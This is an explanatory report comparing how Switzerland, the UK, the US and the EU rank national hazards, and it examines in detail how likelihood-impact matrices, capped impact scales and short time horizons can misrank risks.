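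### Why the Swiss keep attacks on a separate chart

Switzerland does not estimate how likely an attack is. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection considers reliable estimates impossible because attackers are unpredictable and react to security measures, and because there are too few cases for statistics.

Experts instead give each attack a plausibility score from 1 to 5. Half of the score reflects the attackers' intent and ability, which the experts judge from intelligence and past events around the world. The other half reflects how hard the attack would be to carry out, both technically and in the people, money and organisation it would need. In most scenarios, the Federal Intelligence Service alone scores the intelligence part.

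Attacks go on a separate chart, which uses a plausibility score instead of a frequency. Both charts give damage in francs, so readers can compare the damage from attacks and other hazards directly, but not their likelihood. Without a frequency, an attack has no expected loss. Armed conflict is therefore not ranked by expected loss, although it has the highest damage of all 44 scenarios, ahead of the pandemic.

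British officials turn similar judgements into a percentage and plot all the risks together. The Swiss approach takes more account of the limits of what anyone can know, but it doesn't help a minister who has to divide a budget between flood defence and counterterrorism.

Plausibility scores also depend heavily on the scenario. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's public brochure *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) describes individual cyber attacks as "highly plausible" and already happening regularly. Experts instead scored a campaign against several sectors over several months, which they rated only "somewhat plausible" because it would be very complex and they saw no sign of a likely perpetrator.

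### The United States: from one assessment to a promised register

American experts have been sceptical about putting all hazards on one scale. In its 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, a committee of the US National Academies found the department's methods adequate for natural disasters but not for its other decisions, because nobody had tested whether those methods were valid and reliable. The committee also concluded that no single meaningful number could combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters, and advised the department not to attempt a fully integrated assessment at that time.

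A year later the department nevertheless produced the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*. It covered 23 types of event, including natural disasters, accidents and attacks. Events had to be large enough to matter nationally, and for hurricanes, floods and earthquakes the threshold was $100 million in direct economic losses. Analysts estimated how often each type would happen and how much harm it would do in six categories: deaths, injuries and illness, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress, and environmental damage.

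The American assessment set a threshold and grouped every hurricane above it, whereas a British or Swiss score refers to one particular storm, the reasonable worst case. The American frequency therefore covers the whole group, within which damage can vary enormously. The full American results were classified, and the public summary did not rank the events, so outsiders cannot check how much the method affected the order.

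*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) compares ten hazards, from hurricanes and pandemic influenza to a terrorist nuclear explosion, for use with the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks. Researchers describe every hazard in the same format, covering expected deaths, economic damage, and features that affect how people feel about a risk, such as how well scientists understand it. Participants rank the hazards alone, discuss them as a group, and then rank them again.

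Here the weights come from the participants, and nobody has to write them down as a formula. This addresses Vlek's complaint that stakeholders had too little say. It also lets people give extra weight to a harm they find especially frightening, which might be a reasonable preference or a mistake. The result depends on who takes part, and the procedure would be slow for a list of 95 risks like the British one.

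In March 2025 the US government returned to the idea of a national comparison with an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). It gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and deliberate risks to infrastructure. The figures were meant to inform federal budgets and investment by states and companies. This links the register to spending more directly than the British one, so the accuracy of its numbers would matter more.

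The order also called for a review of national preparedness policies, including the 2011 directive behind the earlier assessment. It sought a move away from an "all-hazards approach", which in American usage means building general capabilities that work for any emergency. British planners use their assessment largely to build such capabilities, so the two governments may want a register for different reasons. The deadline was 13 November 2025, and it is unclear what has happened to the register since.

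### What the European Union requires

EU countries must assess their risks but can choose the method. Under the 2013 law on the EU's civil protection mechanism, as amended in 2019, each member state must send the European Commission a summary of its risk assessment every three years. The next summaries are due by the end of 2026. They must cover the main risks and, for those that could cross borders, describe the most important prevention and preparedness measures.

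The European Commission publishes guidelines on risk assessment, but these do not impose a common scale. A "high" risk in one country's summary may therefore mean something different in another's, which makes it hard to combine the national summaries into an assessment of the whole Union. In its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the Commission promised a comprehensive EU-wide assessment of risks and threats.

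The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, compared the assessments of 20 of its members in *National Risk Assessments* (2018). Most of them score scenarios for likelihood and impact. The 20 countries differ mainly in their scales, their choice of hazards and how they use the results.

### How much does a hazard's rank depend on the method?

It is hard to answer this by comparing countries' lists, because the countries differ as well as the methods. Hurricanes rank highly for the Netherlands because the kingdom includes Caribbean islands. It is more useful to take one country's figures and rank them in different ways. The Federal Office for Civil Protection gives enough detail to do this for three scenarios:

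| Scenario | Frequency | Total damage (CHF) | Expected loss per year (CHF) | Swiss rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Once in about 30 years | 100–300 billion | 8.8 billion | 1 |
| Power outage | Once in about 30 years | 3–10 billion | 260 million | 4 |
| Earthquake | Once in about 1,200 years | 100–300 billion | 130 million | 8 |

The power outage ties with the pandemic for first place if officials rank these three hazards by frequency, but it comes last if they rank them by damage. The earthquake matches the pandemic in damage or comes close. If officials rank the hazards by expected loss, the outage is second and the earthquake third. The pandemic is first or joint first in all three rankings because it is both frequent and very damaging.

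Other countries also rank a pandemic high. An event that happens once in 30 years has about a 15% chance of happening within five years, which falls in the 5–25% band on the British scale. British officials put their own pandemic scenario in the same band, and 15,000 deaths would be in their top band for impact. The Dutch place a pandemic among their top nine scenarios and among the two with the greatest impact. The result doesn't seem to depend much on how the three governments combine the scores, although they learned from one another and had all recently been through Covid-19.

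The ranking of power failure varies more between countries. The British scenario is the collapse of the whole national grid, which officials rate as catastrophic but unlikely. The Swiss scenario is an outage lasting two to four days in several cantons (the country's regions), which is more likely and much less damaging. Switzerland has a separate scenario for an electricity shortage, in which supply falls by 30% for 12 weeks in winter, and it ranks second, behind the pandemic. In the Dutch ranking, a blackout is outside the top nine. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of scenario rather than the calculations.

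Governments choose different digital hazards to assess, so their lists differ widely. The Swiss dropped their scenario for the failure of a data centre, partly because cloud services had made a total loss of data less realistic. The Dutch put an attack on a cloud provider in their top nine. In July 2026 the British added two entries for disruption to data infrastructure. All three decisions could be reasonable, because moving data to the cloud can make the failure of one building less serious and the failure of one large provider more serious.

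Rankings made with one method can also change for good reasons. Swissinfo's *Power shortage, pandemic seen as greatest risks to Switzerland* reported that in 2015 the Swiss ranked an electricity shortage first, followed by a pandemic and a heatwave. The pandemic now ranks first, partly because the government has prepared for shortages with new rules for rationing electricity, so officials no longer expect rolling blackouts in that scenario. The higher monetary value assigned to a death probably contributed too, since a pandemic would kill many more people than a shortage.

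A government that adopted another country's method would probably still rank a pandemic at or near the top. It would probably see larger changes for rare catastrophes such as earthquakes and sea floods, whose rank depends on how much weight the method gives likelihood, and for attacks, which the Swiss do not rank against other hazards.

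## Does a likelihood-impact matrix rank risks correctly?

A matrix can reliably separate very large risks from very small ones if its designers choose the bands carefully. It is much less reliable for risks of similar size, and changing the bands mostly moves the errors to other risks. The British government publishes its thresholds, so outsiders can estimate how large the errors in its matrix could be.

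Whether a matrix ranks risks correctly depends on the standard, and critics mostly use expected loss, which is probability multiplied by the size of the harm. By that standard, a 10% chance of 100 deaths ranks equally with a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, since the expected loss is 10 deaths in both cases. A government could reasonably worry more about the second, because 1,000 deaths at once might overwhelm services that can cope with 100. It would then need a formula that gives extra weight to large disasters, but most of the problems below would remain, because they come from sorting continuous quantities into a few boxes.

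### Cox's rules for colouring a grid

Many matrices use colours to show priority, typically green for the lowest, yellow for the middle and red for the highest. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum sorts the cells of its local matrix into four levels, from low to critical. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined how far such levels can agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the argument step by step.

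Cox starts from three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and harm cannot take a risk from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.
- Consistent colouring: risks with the same expected loss have the same colour.

No grid can fully meet the third condition. On ordinary scales, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because the probability has to fall as the harm rises. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through cells. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green cells and allows inconsistencies in the yellow ones.

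Weak consistency alone means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. If they shared an edge, the curve of equal expected loss through its midpoint would slope, so part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which violates weak consistency.

For a similar reason, no cell in the left-hand column or the bottom row can be red. If both scales start at zero, the curve for a very small expected loss passes through every cell in both, including the green cell in the corner. A red cell there would contain risks smaller than some of those in the green cell.

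If a matrix meets all three conditions, its left-hand column and bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom can be red. A three-by-three grid in three colours therefore has only one valid pattern, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red.

On a five-by-five grid like the British one, the rules allow red only in the nine cells at the top right. Both radiation accidents in the catastrophic row of the 2026 matrix have a likelihood below 1%, so they could never be red, however many people they might kill. That result looks wrong, and it depends partly on the assumption that the lowest bands extend to zero. The UK's entry threshold for non-malicious risks is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.005% over five years. The likelihoods of non-malicious risks in the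 left-hand column can therefore differ by a factor of about 40, but they cannot be arbitrarily small. This weakens the case for treating the whole column as low priority.

### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox's most striking result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Take a grid with two rows and two columns, in which probability and harm both run from 0 to 1 and the boundary on each axis is at 0.5. A risk is low if it is below 0.5 on both axes, medium if it is above 0.5 on one of them, and high if it is above on both. Now suppose that all the risks lie on the line p = 0.75 − c, where p is the probability and c is the harm. Some points on that line are:

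| Probability | Harm | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

On this line, a risk with harm c has a likelihood of 0.75 − c, so its expected loss is c × (0.75 − c). Low risks are those with a harm between 0.25 and 0.5. Expected loss in that range is smallest at the two ends, where it equals 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, so every low risk has an expected loss of at least 0.125. Every medium risk lies outside that range and has an expected loss of at most 0.125. Whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it therefore ranks the one with the smaller expected loss higher.

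If the risks are spread evenly along the line, a third of them are rated low and two-thirds medium. Two randomly chosen risks then have different ratings in four cases out of nine, and the matrix ranks them in the wrong order every time. In the other five cases, they tie. Someone who used the matrix and tossed a coin to break ties would be right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who only tossed a coin.

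This is an extreme case, but Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data on infections that can spread through blood transfusions. They took the frequency of 12 infections, mostly among Canadian blood donors, and judged their severity using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. HIV was very rare and very severe, while the Epstein-Barr virus was common and fairly mild. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the pattern Cox warned about.

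Even so, the matrix put none of the 12 infections in the wrong order across colours. The researchers found errors only when they generated four hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium although their expected loss was well below that of a real virus rated low. The researchers concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions without determining them. The evidence is thin, since none of the 12 infections reached the two highest categories. The matrix also had logarithmic scales, with each band about ten times the one below, which probably helped it avoid errors, whereas Cox's example has two equal bands on each axis.

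This problem should affect the British register less than the blood data. In the 2026 matrix, the average likelihood score is 3.2 in the "significant" row, 2.8 in "moderate" and 2.9 in "limited". The six catastrophic risks are a little less likely on average, but likelihood and impact are almost uncorrelated across these rows. The exact values within each cell, which the government doesn't publish, could still be negatively correlated.

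### How wrong can the British matrix be?

A matrix can misrank risks even when likelihood and impact are not negatively correlated. Suppose a flood has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years and would kill 990 people, while a storm has a 6% chance and would kill 210. The expected loss is 48.5 deaths for the flood and 12.6 for the storm. Under the thresholds in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), both score 4 for impact if deaths decide the score. The flood scores 3 for likelihood because its chance is just under 5%, and the storm scores 4. The matrix puts the storm in the same row as the flood but one column further right, so the storm looks like the larger risk even though its expected loss is about a quarter of the flood's.

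This is a rank reversal. A related fault is range compression, in which very different risks get the same position. The most crowded cell in the 2026 matrix has 11 points, all with moderate impact and a likelihood of 1–5%. One risk in that cell could have a 1% chance of killing 41 people and another a 5% chance of killing 200, which is an expected death toll nearly 25 times as large. In the blood data, the lowest category covered a thousandfold range.

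The logarithmic scales limit how large the reversals can be. For deaths, each step up either axis multiplies the quantity by about five, so moving one column to the right has about the same effect on expected loss as moving one row up. Cells whose two scores have the same sum therefore cover nearly the same range:

| Likelihood score + impact score | Cells (likelihood, impact) | Expected deaths |
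|---|---|---|
| 6 | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | 0.4–10 |
| 7 | (3, 4), (4, 3) | 2–50 |
| 8 | (4, 4) | 10–250 |

If two risks have the same sum of likelihood and impact scores, the matrix can't show which has the higher expected loss. If their sums differ by one, the risk with the higher sum probably has the higher expected loss, but the other's could be up to about five times larger. If the sums differ by two or more, the matrix ranks the risks correctly. Officials could colour the cells green up to a sum of 6, yellow at 7 and red from 8, and every red risk would then have a higher expected loss than every green one. The exception is the top left corner, because the highest impact band has no upper limit, so even a very rare event there could have a very large expected loss.

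If deaths decided every impact score, these bands would determine the order of about half the possible pairs among the 71 points above the "minor" row in the 2026 matrix. According to Cox, typical matrices can do this for only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Cox's hazards are random and the British ones are not, but they suggest that the British grid is fairly good for a risk matrix.

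The matrix works less well for other kinds of harm. Financial losses rise tenfold with each impact level, so a step up in impact counts for about twice as much as a step up in likelihood, and adding the two scores no longer ranks risks reliably.

### Choices that move a risk without changing it

A matrix also depends on conventions unrelated to the hazards, such as how its cells are coloured. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013) examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry and found that the matrices in most of them were coloured inconsistently, so that some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

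They also showed that the ranking can depend on whether 5 means the most serious level or the least serious. Many organisations multiply the likelihood score by the impact score. On a five-by-five grid, a middling risk might score 3 on both axes, and a very rare catastrophe might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. If high scores are serious, the products are 9 and 5, and the middling risk ranks first. If low scores are serious, the catastrophe scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while the middling risk still scores 3 on both. The products are the same, but the lower one now ranks first, so the catastrophe moves to the top.

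The error comes from multiplying the labels. Each step on a logarithmic scale represents multiplication by a fixed factor, so the scores should be added. Both risks then total 6 and rank about equal, whether the labels run from low to high or high to low. The UK does not publish a combined score for likelihood and impact, so this error does not affect its matrix, although a reader could introduce it by multiplying the two scores.

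Cut-offs cause problems even when scores aren't multiplied. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a trade report on the same research, explains that tiny changes in the boundaries between bands can change the ranking. If British officials moved the boundary between likelihood scores 3 and 4 from 5% to 4.5%, the flood and the storm in the earlier example would share a cell. There is no scientific method for setting the boundaries, and according to SPE, staff at many companies use the ranges in their own best-practice documents.

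A similar problem can occur before a risk reaches the grid, when analysts convert scores into categories. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* uses an example from Cox and colleagues in which analysts score two biological weapons from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. They label scores of 1–2 "low", 3–4 "medium" and 5–6 "high". The first weapon's scores of 3, 3 and 6 become medium, medium and high, so it ranks above the second, whose three 4s all become medium. Multiplying the original scores reverses the order, giving 54 for the first weapon and 64 for the second.

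British analysts could make the same mistake when assessing attacks if they turned their judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability into words before combining them. The published method doesn't rule this out.

The British register assesses attacks over two years and other hazards over five, so equally likely risks can get different scores. An attack with a constant 4% chance in any two years scores 3 for likelihood. An accident that is equally likely in any given year has a 9.7% chance over five years, so it scores 4 and appears one column further right. Officials have a good reason for using a shorter period for attacks, but they could convert both likelihoods to annual rates before plotting them.

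A risk's position in the matrix also depends on how finely officials divide a hazard. The three flood entries in the 2026 matrix all have a significant impact and a likelihood of 1–5%. If each had a 4% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one such flood would be 11.5%. A single entry for "severe flooding" would then be one column further right. The international standard for risk assessment methods, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, lists among the limitations of matrices that users cannot add up low risks to see whether they amount to a medium one. To judge whether flooding as a whole matters more than power failure, officials need the underlying probabilities.

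### How people read the grid

Readers can add to the matrix's own errors if they treat a score of 4 as only slightly more than a score of 3, when it means about five times as much. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested for this mistake in two randomized online experiments that used the UK register's likelihood bands and hypothetical flood risks. The participants were broadly representative of the British population by age and sex.

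The first experiment had 1,426 participants. Each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required comparing risks and using the non-linear scales. For example, they read about a council's efforts to reduce two flood risks and had to decide which risk's likelihood had fallen more.

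People could read positions off the grid but were poor at comparing them. With the standard matrix, they got an average of 6.8 of the eight basic questions right but only 7.6 of the 18 comparisons. The average for comparisons was 7.2 with text and 7.75 with the logarithmic matrix, the only matrix that did significantly better than text. The format made no significant difference for people who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to rule out a small effect.

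The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also tested the labels on the axes. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. Participants made an average of 7.6 correct comparisons with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.4 with the 1 to 625 labels. The effect size was f = 0.41, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.4 is large. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could read directly off the 1 to 625 labels. When the researchers removed these questions, the effect size was still 0.34.

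The shape of the matrix mattered much less, with an effect of 0.09 and no significant difference between any two formats. With the new labels, participants who read a paragraph of text and a separate key got 10.9 comparisons right. Those who used the best matrix, with the new labels, growing cells and explanations printed on its axes, got 11.05 right. In that setting, most of the benefit came from the numbers, and the grid added very little. The researchers note that participants saw only one or two risks at a time. A grid might help much more with the 73 points in the British matrix, which would be hard to compare in prose.

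The government adopted the less effective half of this advice, the growing cells. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research centre behind the experiments, notes that the 2020 register used them. The 2023 and 2025 editions kept them, but also kept the labels 1 to 5. Their likelihood axis shows percentages, but so did the versions that people did badly on in the experiment. The impact axis has only a number and a word such as "significant", so it is even less helpful to readers.

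Relabelling the likelihood axis would be easy, but the impact axis is harder because deaths rise fivefold with each level and costs rise tenfold, so no single set of numbers would be exact. The new labels might also be unpopular at first. In the second experiment, 42% of participants preferred the ordinary labels and 35% the new ones, although people who had just spent a few minutes using the new labels liked both about equally.

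People who are experienced with numbers can still make these mistakes. In a survey that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. The Winton Centre reports that colouring the cells also biases people's choices about which risk to reduce, and that the effect is greatest among highly numerate people, perhaps because they are more confident in using the colours as a shortcut.

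Participants in both experiments also slightly preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood when the cost was the same. In the first experiment, the average was 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always choosing likelihood) to 1 (always choosing impact). The format of the matrix made no difference to this preference. It may reflect a real aversion to disasters, in which case expected loss does not quite measure what the public wants, but it is too weak to justify a very different ranking.

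### What a better grid cannot fix

Better labels, logarithmic bands and equal assessment periods would remove much of the error, but officials would still have to decide which level of harm to enter. Suppose an accident has a 90% chance of killing 20 people and a 10% chance of killing 2,000. Its impact score is 2 if officials use the most likely outcome, 4 if they use the average of 218 deaths, and 5 if they use the worst outcome. Cox warns that when consequences are uncertain, different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, even when the bands are carefully defined.

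The UK's reasonable worst case reduces this ambiguity but makes the ranking depend on the choice of scenario. A commenter on the Eight to Late post, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected more fundamentally that probability and impact each have a range of possible values, so multiplying two single numbers is a mistake. The blogger agreed in principle but replied that many organisations lack the data or money for anything better.

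Even a perfect ranking would not show where to spend money. In the earlier example, the flood had an expected loss of 48.5 deaths and the storm 12.6. If £10 million could cut either the flood risk by 2% or the storm risk by half, spending it on the flood would prevent about one death on average, while spending it on the storm would prevent about six, so the money would be better spent on the smaller risk. A matrix does not show how much it would cost to reduce each risk or how well the measures would work, which is why Cox concludes that its categories cannot be the basis for allocating resources effectively.

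Defenders of matrices usually reply that they serve another purpose. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. But he argues that they still provide some consistency, keep a workshop on track and prompt a good discussion, which can be more useful than the rating. This is plausible, but it mainly supports holding the discussion, which a group could also base on a table of estimates. According to JPT, the petroleum engineers' magazine, Thomas and colleagues found no studies showing that matrices improve decisions. The later experiments tested whether people understand matrices, not whether they make better decisions with them.

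The British government has a stronger version of this defence, because the Cabinet Office intends the assessment as a basis for planning for consequences that different risks share, and the exact order of the risks hardly matters for that. The matrix also works reasonably well for deciding which risks need their own plans, since that mostly depends on large differences in scale, except when a risk is near the boundary.

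The defence is weaker when the UK government invites businesses to use the scales to compare threats and set priorities, because the matrix is not accurate enough to rank risks in the same cell or neighbouring ones. The simplest remedy would be to publish more of the numbers behind the scores, as Switzerland does. The British figures would need wide ranges to avoid false precision, and some would have to stay secret. But readers could then see, for example, that one risk had a likelihood of 4–6% and another 5–20%, rather than only which side of a 5% line each was placed on.

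## What do capped impact scales and short time horizons leave out?

The top level of the British impact scale starts just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as one that kills a million. The likelihood scale covers only what might happen within two or five years. The open-ended top level and short time horizon don't matter much for train crashes or storms, but they do for rare events that could kill a large part of the population and for dangers that are still growing.

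### One score from a thousand deaths upwards

Suppose a chemical accident has a 20% chance of happening within five years and would kill 1,100 people, while an epidemic has a 6% chance and would kill 500,000. Expected deaths are 220 for the accident and 30,000 for the epidemic, about 136 times as many. Yet both risks score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so they share a cell. Two risks in the same cell in the middle of the grid can differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 25 at most, but the top row has no upper limit on impact, so the difference there is limited only by the size of the population.

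A pandemic and the loss of drinking water share this cell in the 2026 matrix. The Cabinet Office entry for a pandemic assumes that nobody takes countermeasures and that 2.5% of people with symptoms die. If half of the UK's 69 million people fell ill, as the government's guide assumes, about 860,000 would die. The guide gives no death toll for the loss of drinking water. The loss of drinking water might belong in that cell, but readers can't tell from the matrix whether it would be nearly as harmful as the pandemic or only a hundredth as harmful.

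If officials had continued the fivefold steps of the lower bands, the scale for deaths would look like this:

| Score | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | The chemical accident |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | The epidemic |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | The official pandemic scenario |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | The whole population of the UK |

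The real scale has four bands for the first 1,000 deaths and a single band for anything higher, although that higher range would fill seven bands of the same width.

The cap also hides changes in a risk. If vaccines and treatments cut the death toll of the pandemic scenario by 99%, to 8,600, its impact score would still be 5. The score would also stay at 5 if the scenario turned out to be too mild. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, traced the scenario's 2.5% fatality ratio to a 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), and said the figure appeared to be too low. It quoted the government's modelling advisers, who wrote in 2018 that a higher ratio "cannot be ruled out". At 10%, about 3.4 million people would die, and hospitals and mortuaries would need very different plans.

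Other countries have the same problem. Kevin Kohler's 2023 comparison of nine national assessments, cited by the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, found that only the Swiss and the Dutch had top impact categories that roughly matched Covid-19, and even those could not separate Covid-19 from something worse. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a country that took no part in it, and found the upper categories "seriously inadequate".

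Capping the impact scale is reasonable if the only decision is whether to write a plan, since any disaster with more than 1,000 deaths arguably needs its own plan and finer scores wouldn't change that. The argument for the cap is much weaker if a minister has to decide how large the plan should be, or which of two catastrophes to spend money on.

### Why the largest events can dominate the total

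The cap matters little for hazards whose largest disasters contribute only a small share of expected deaths. Road deaths, for example, come overwhelmingly from small accidents, so an estimate of the total that ignored every crash with more than 100 victims would still be about right. Other hazards have heavy-tailed losses, which means that the likelihood of an event falls slowly as its size increases. A few extreme events can then account for most of the harm.

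If events with ten times as many deaths are more than ten times rarer, small events cause most of the deaths. If they are less than ten times rarer, the largest events do, and if they are exactly ten times rarer, events of every size contribute equally.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* has illustrative figures for biological threats in which each class of event is ten times rarer than the one below but about a hundred times as deadly. The last two columns add the expected deaths and the British impact scores:

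| Class | Expected events per century | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per century | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 | 100–1,000 | 1–2 |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 3–4 |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 5 |

The one disaster accounts for about 90% of the expected deaths. If an analyst applied the cap literally and counted every toll above 1,000 as 1,000, the disaster would contribute only 1,000 expected deaths, no more than the middle class in the table. These round numbers are illustrative, but a cap can reverse priorities in this way when losses are heavy-tailed.

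Recent history fits the pattern, with one disaster killing several times as many people as all the others this century combined. According to Boyd and Wilson, Covid-19 accounts for 95% of this century's disaster deaths, even on the official count. The other 5% includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 Myanmar cyclone and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed about 200,000 people each. The 95% looks slightly too high, because those three disasters add up to about 600,000 deaths and the official Covid-19 toll is about seven million, so the share can't be more than about 92%.

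Heavy tails also make past experience misleading, because a country can go for decades without seeing the kind of event that matters most, such as a nuclear war. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates an annual hazard of roughly 0.1–1% for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert, and cautions that a short period of observation only weakly constrains such estimates. If the annual risk were 0.1%, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be 92%. At 1%, it would still be 45%. Eighty years without a nuclear war is therefore unsurprising on either estimate, although one risk is ten times the other.

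### Converting between two years, five years and a century

A probability means little unless the period is stated. If the annual chance of an event is p and stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that it does not happen in any of those years.

| Annual chance | Two years | Five years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
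| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 23% | 79% | 99% |

A 1% annual risk therefore scores 3 on the British scale, just below the 5% line, although it has a 63% chance of happening within a century. In a post for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, Boyd, Payne and Wilson overstated the chance when they wrote that catastrophes with a 1% annual chance would be "almost inevitable sometime this century". The chance was about 54% for the part of the century that remained when they wrote, and it takes roughly 300 years to reach 95%.

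The same formula shows how much the shorter period for attacks lowers their scores relative to other hazards. If the danger stays constant, a 3% chance over two years becomes 1 − 0.97^2.5, or 7.3%, over five. That is one likelihood band higher, and similar moves happen along the whole scale:

| Chance over two years | Same danger over five years | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.37% | 1 to 2 |
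| 0.6% | 1.5% | 2 to 3 |
| 3% | 7.3% | 3 to 4 |
| 15% | 33% | 4 to 5 |

Some attacks would stay in the same band, such as one with a 1.5% chance over two years, which has a 3.7% chance over five. If the likelihoods of attacks were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the attacks in the second, third and fourth columns would move one column to the right.

When the UK Government published this scale in 2023, it said that a single set of scores would "allow like-for-like comparison between risks". The 2026 matrix puts conventional attacks on infrastructure in the same cell as the three kinds of flood. If the attacks had a 3% chance over two years and a flood had a 3% chance over five, the matrix would show them as equally likely, even though their annual chances would be about 1.5% and 0.6%.

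Officials could avoid this by converting five-year likelihoods to two-year ones instead. A flood with a 5% chance over five years has a 2% chance over two, and calculating that doesn't require predicting what a terrorist group will want in 2031.

In 2023, officials extended the assessment period for non-malicious risks from two years to five because they thought they could judge those risks with confidence further ahead. The change also makes editions harder to compare. If the likelihood bands stay the same, the longer period alone could move an unchanged hazard one column to the right.

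### Dangers that build slowly

Converting a likelihood from a short period to a longer one only works if the annual chance stays constant. If the chance is growing, a short period covers only the years when it is lowest. Suppose the annual chance of some disaster is 0.1% now and doubles every five years. The chance over the next five years is about 0.5%, which scores 2. Over 20 years it is about 7%, more than three times what a constant 0.1% would give. If a defence takes 15 years to build, the government has to decide whether to build it while the score is still 2.

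Flooding in England is a real but less extreme example. The 2026 guide reports that 6.3 million properties are at risk today and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. A five-year assessment leaves out almost all of that increase, even though a house built next year will still be standing in 2050.

In September 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the government had considered climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly, when it updated the register. Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register covers discrete emergencies "likely to occur over the next two-five years". ("Likely" is too strong, since most entries have a chance of 25% or less.) For long-term challenges, Jarvis pointed to the separate analysis of chronic risks. He didn't mention tipping points, which don't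 fit well in either document because the change might be sudden but could be decades away.

Other governments have looked further ahead. A US law requires federal officials to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. To support that work, RAND (2024) assessed artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. European Commission guidance, according to Kohler as cited by Boyd and Wilson, recommends a horizon of at least 25–35 years and the inclusion of any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income. For the UK that would be something like £18 billion, which is near the bottom of the top British band for economic cost and so about where the British scale stops measuring differences in harm.

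### How assumptions reorder a list

In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson tested how much a national risk ranking depends on choices that its readers rarely see. They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and death tolls, and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied the scenario used for each risk (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule.

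A discount rate makes future harm count for less. At 3% a year, a death in 50 years counts for about 23% of a death today. Changing the assumptions led to a different order in seven of the eight analyses. Boyd and Wilson also plotted the six risks. Three of them, B, D and F, were close together in the top right of the chart, where a coloured matrix would give them all the highest priority, even though D had 20 times as many expected deaths as B.

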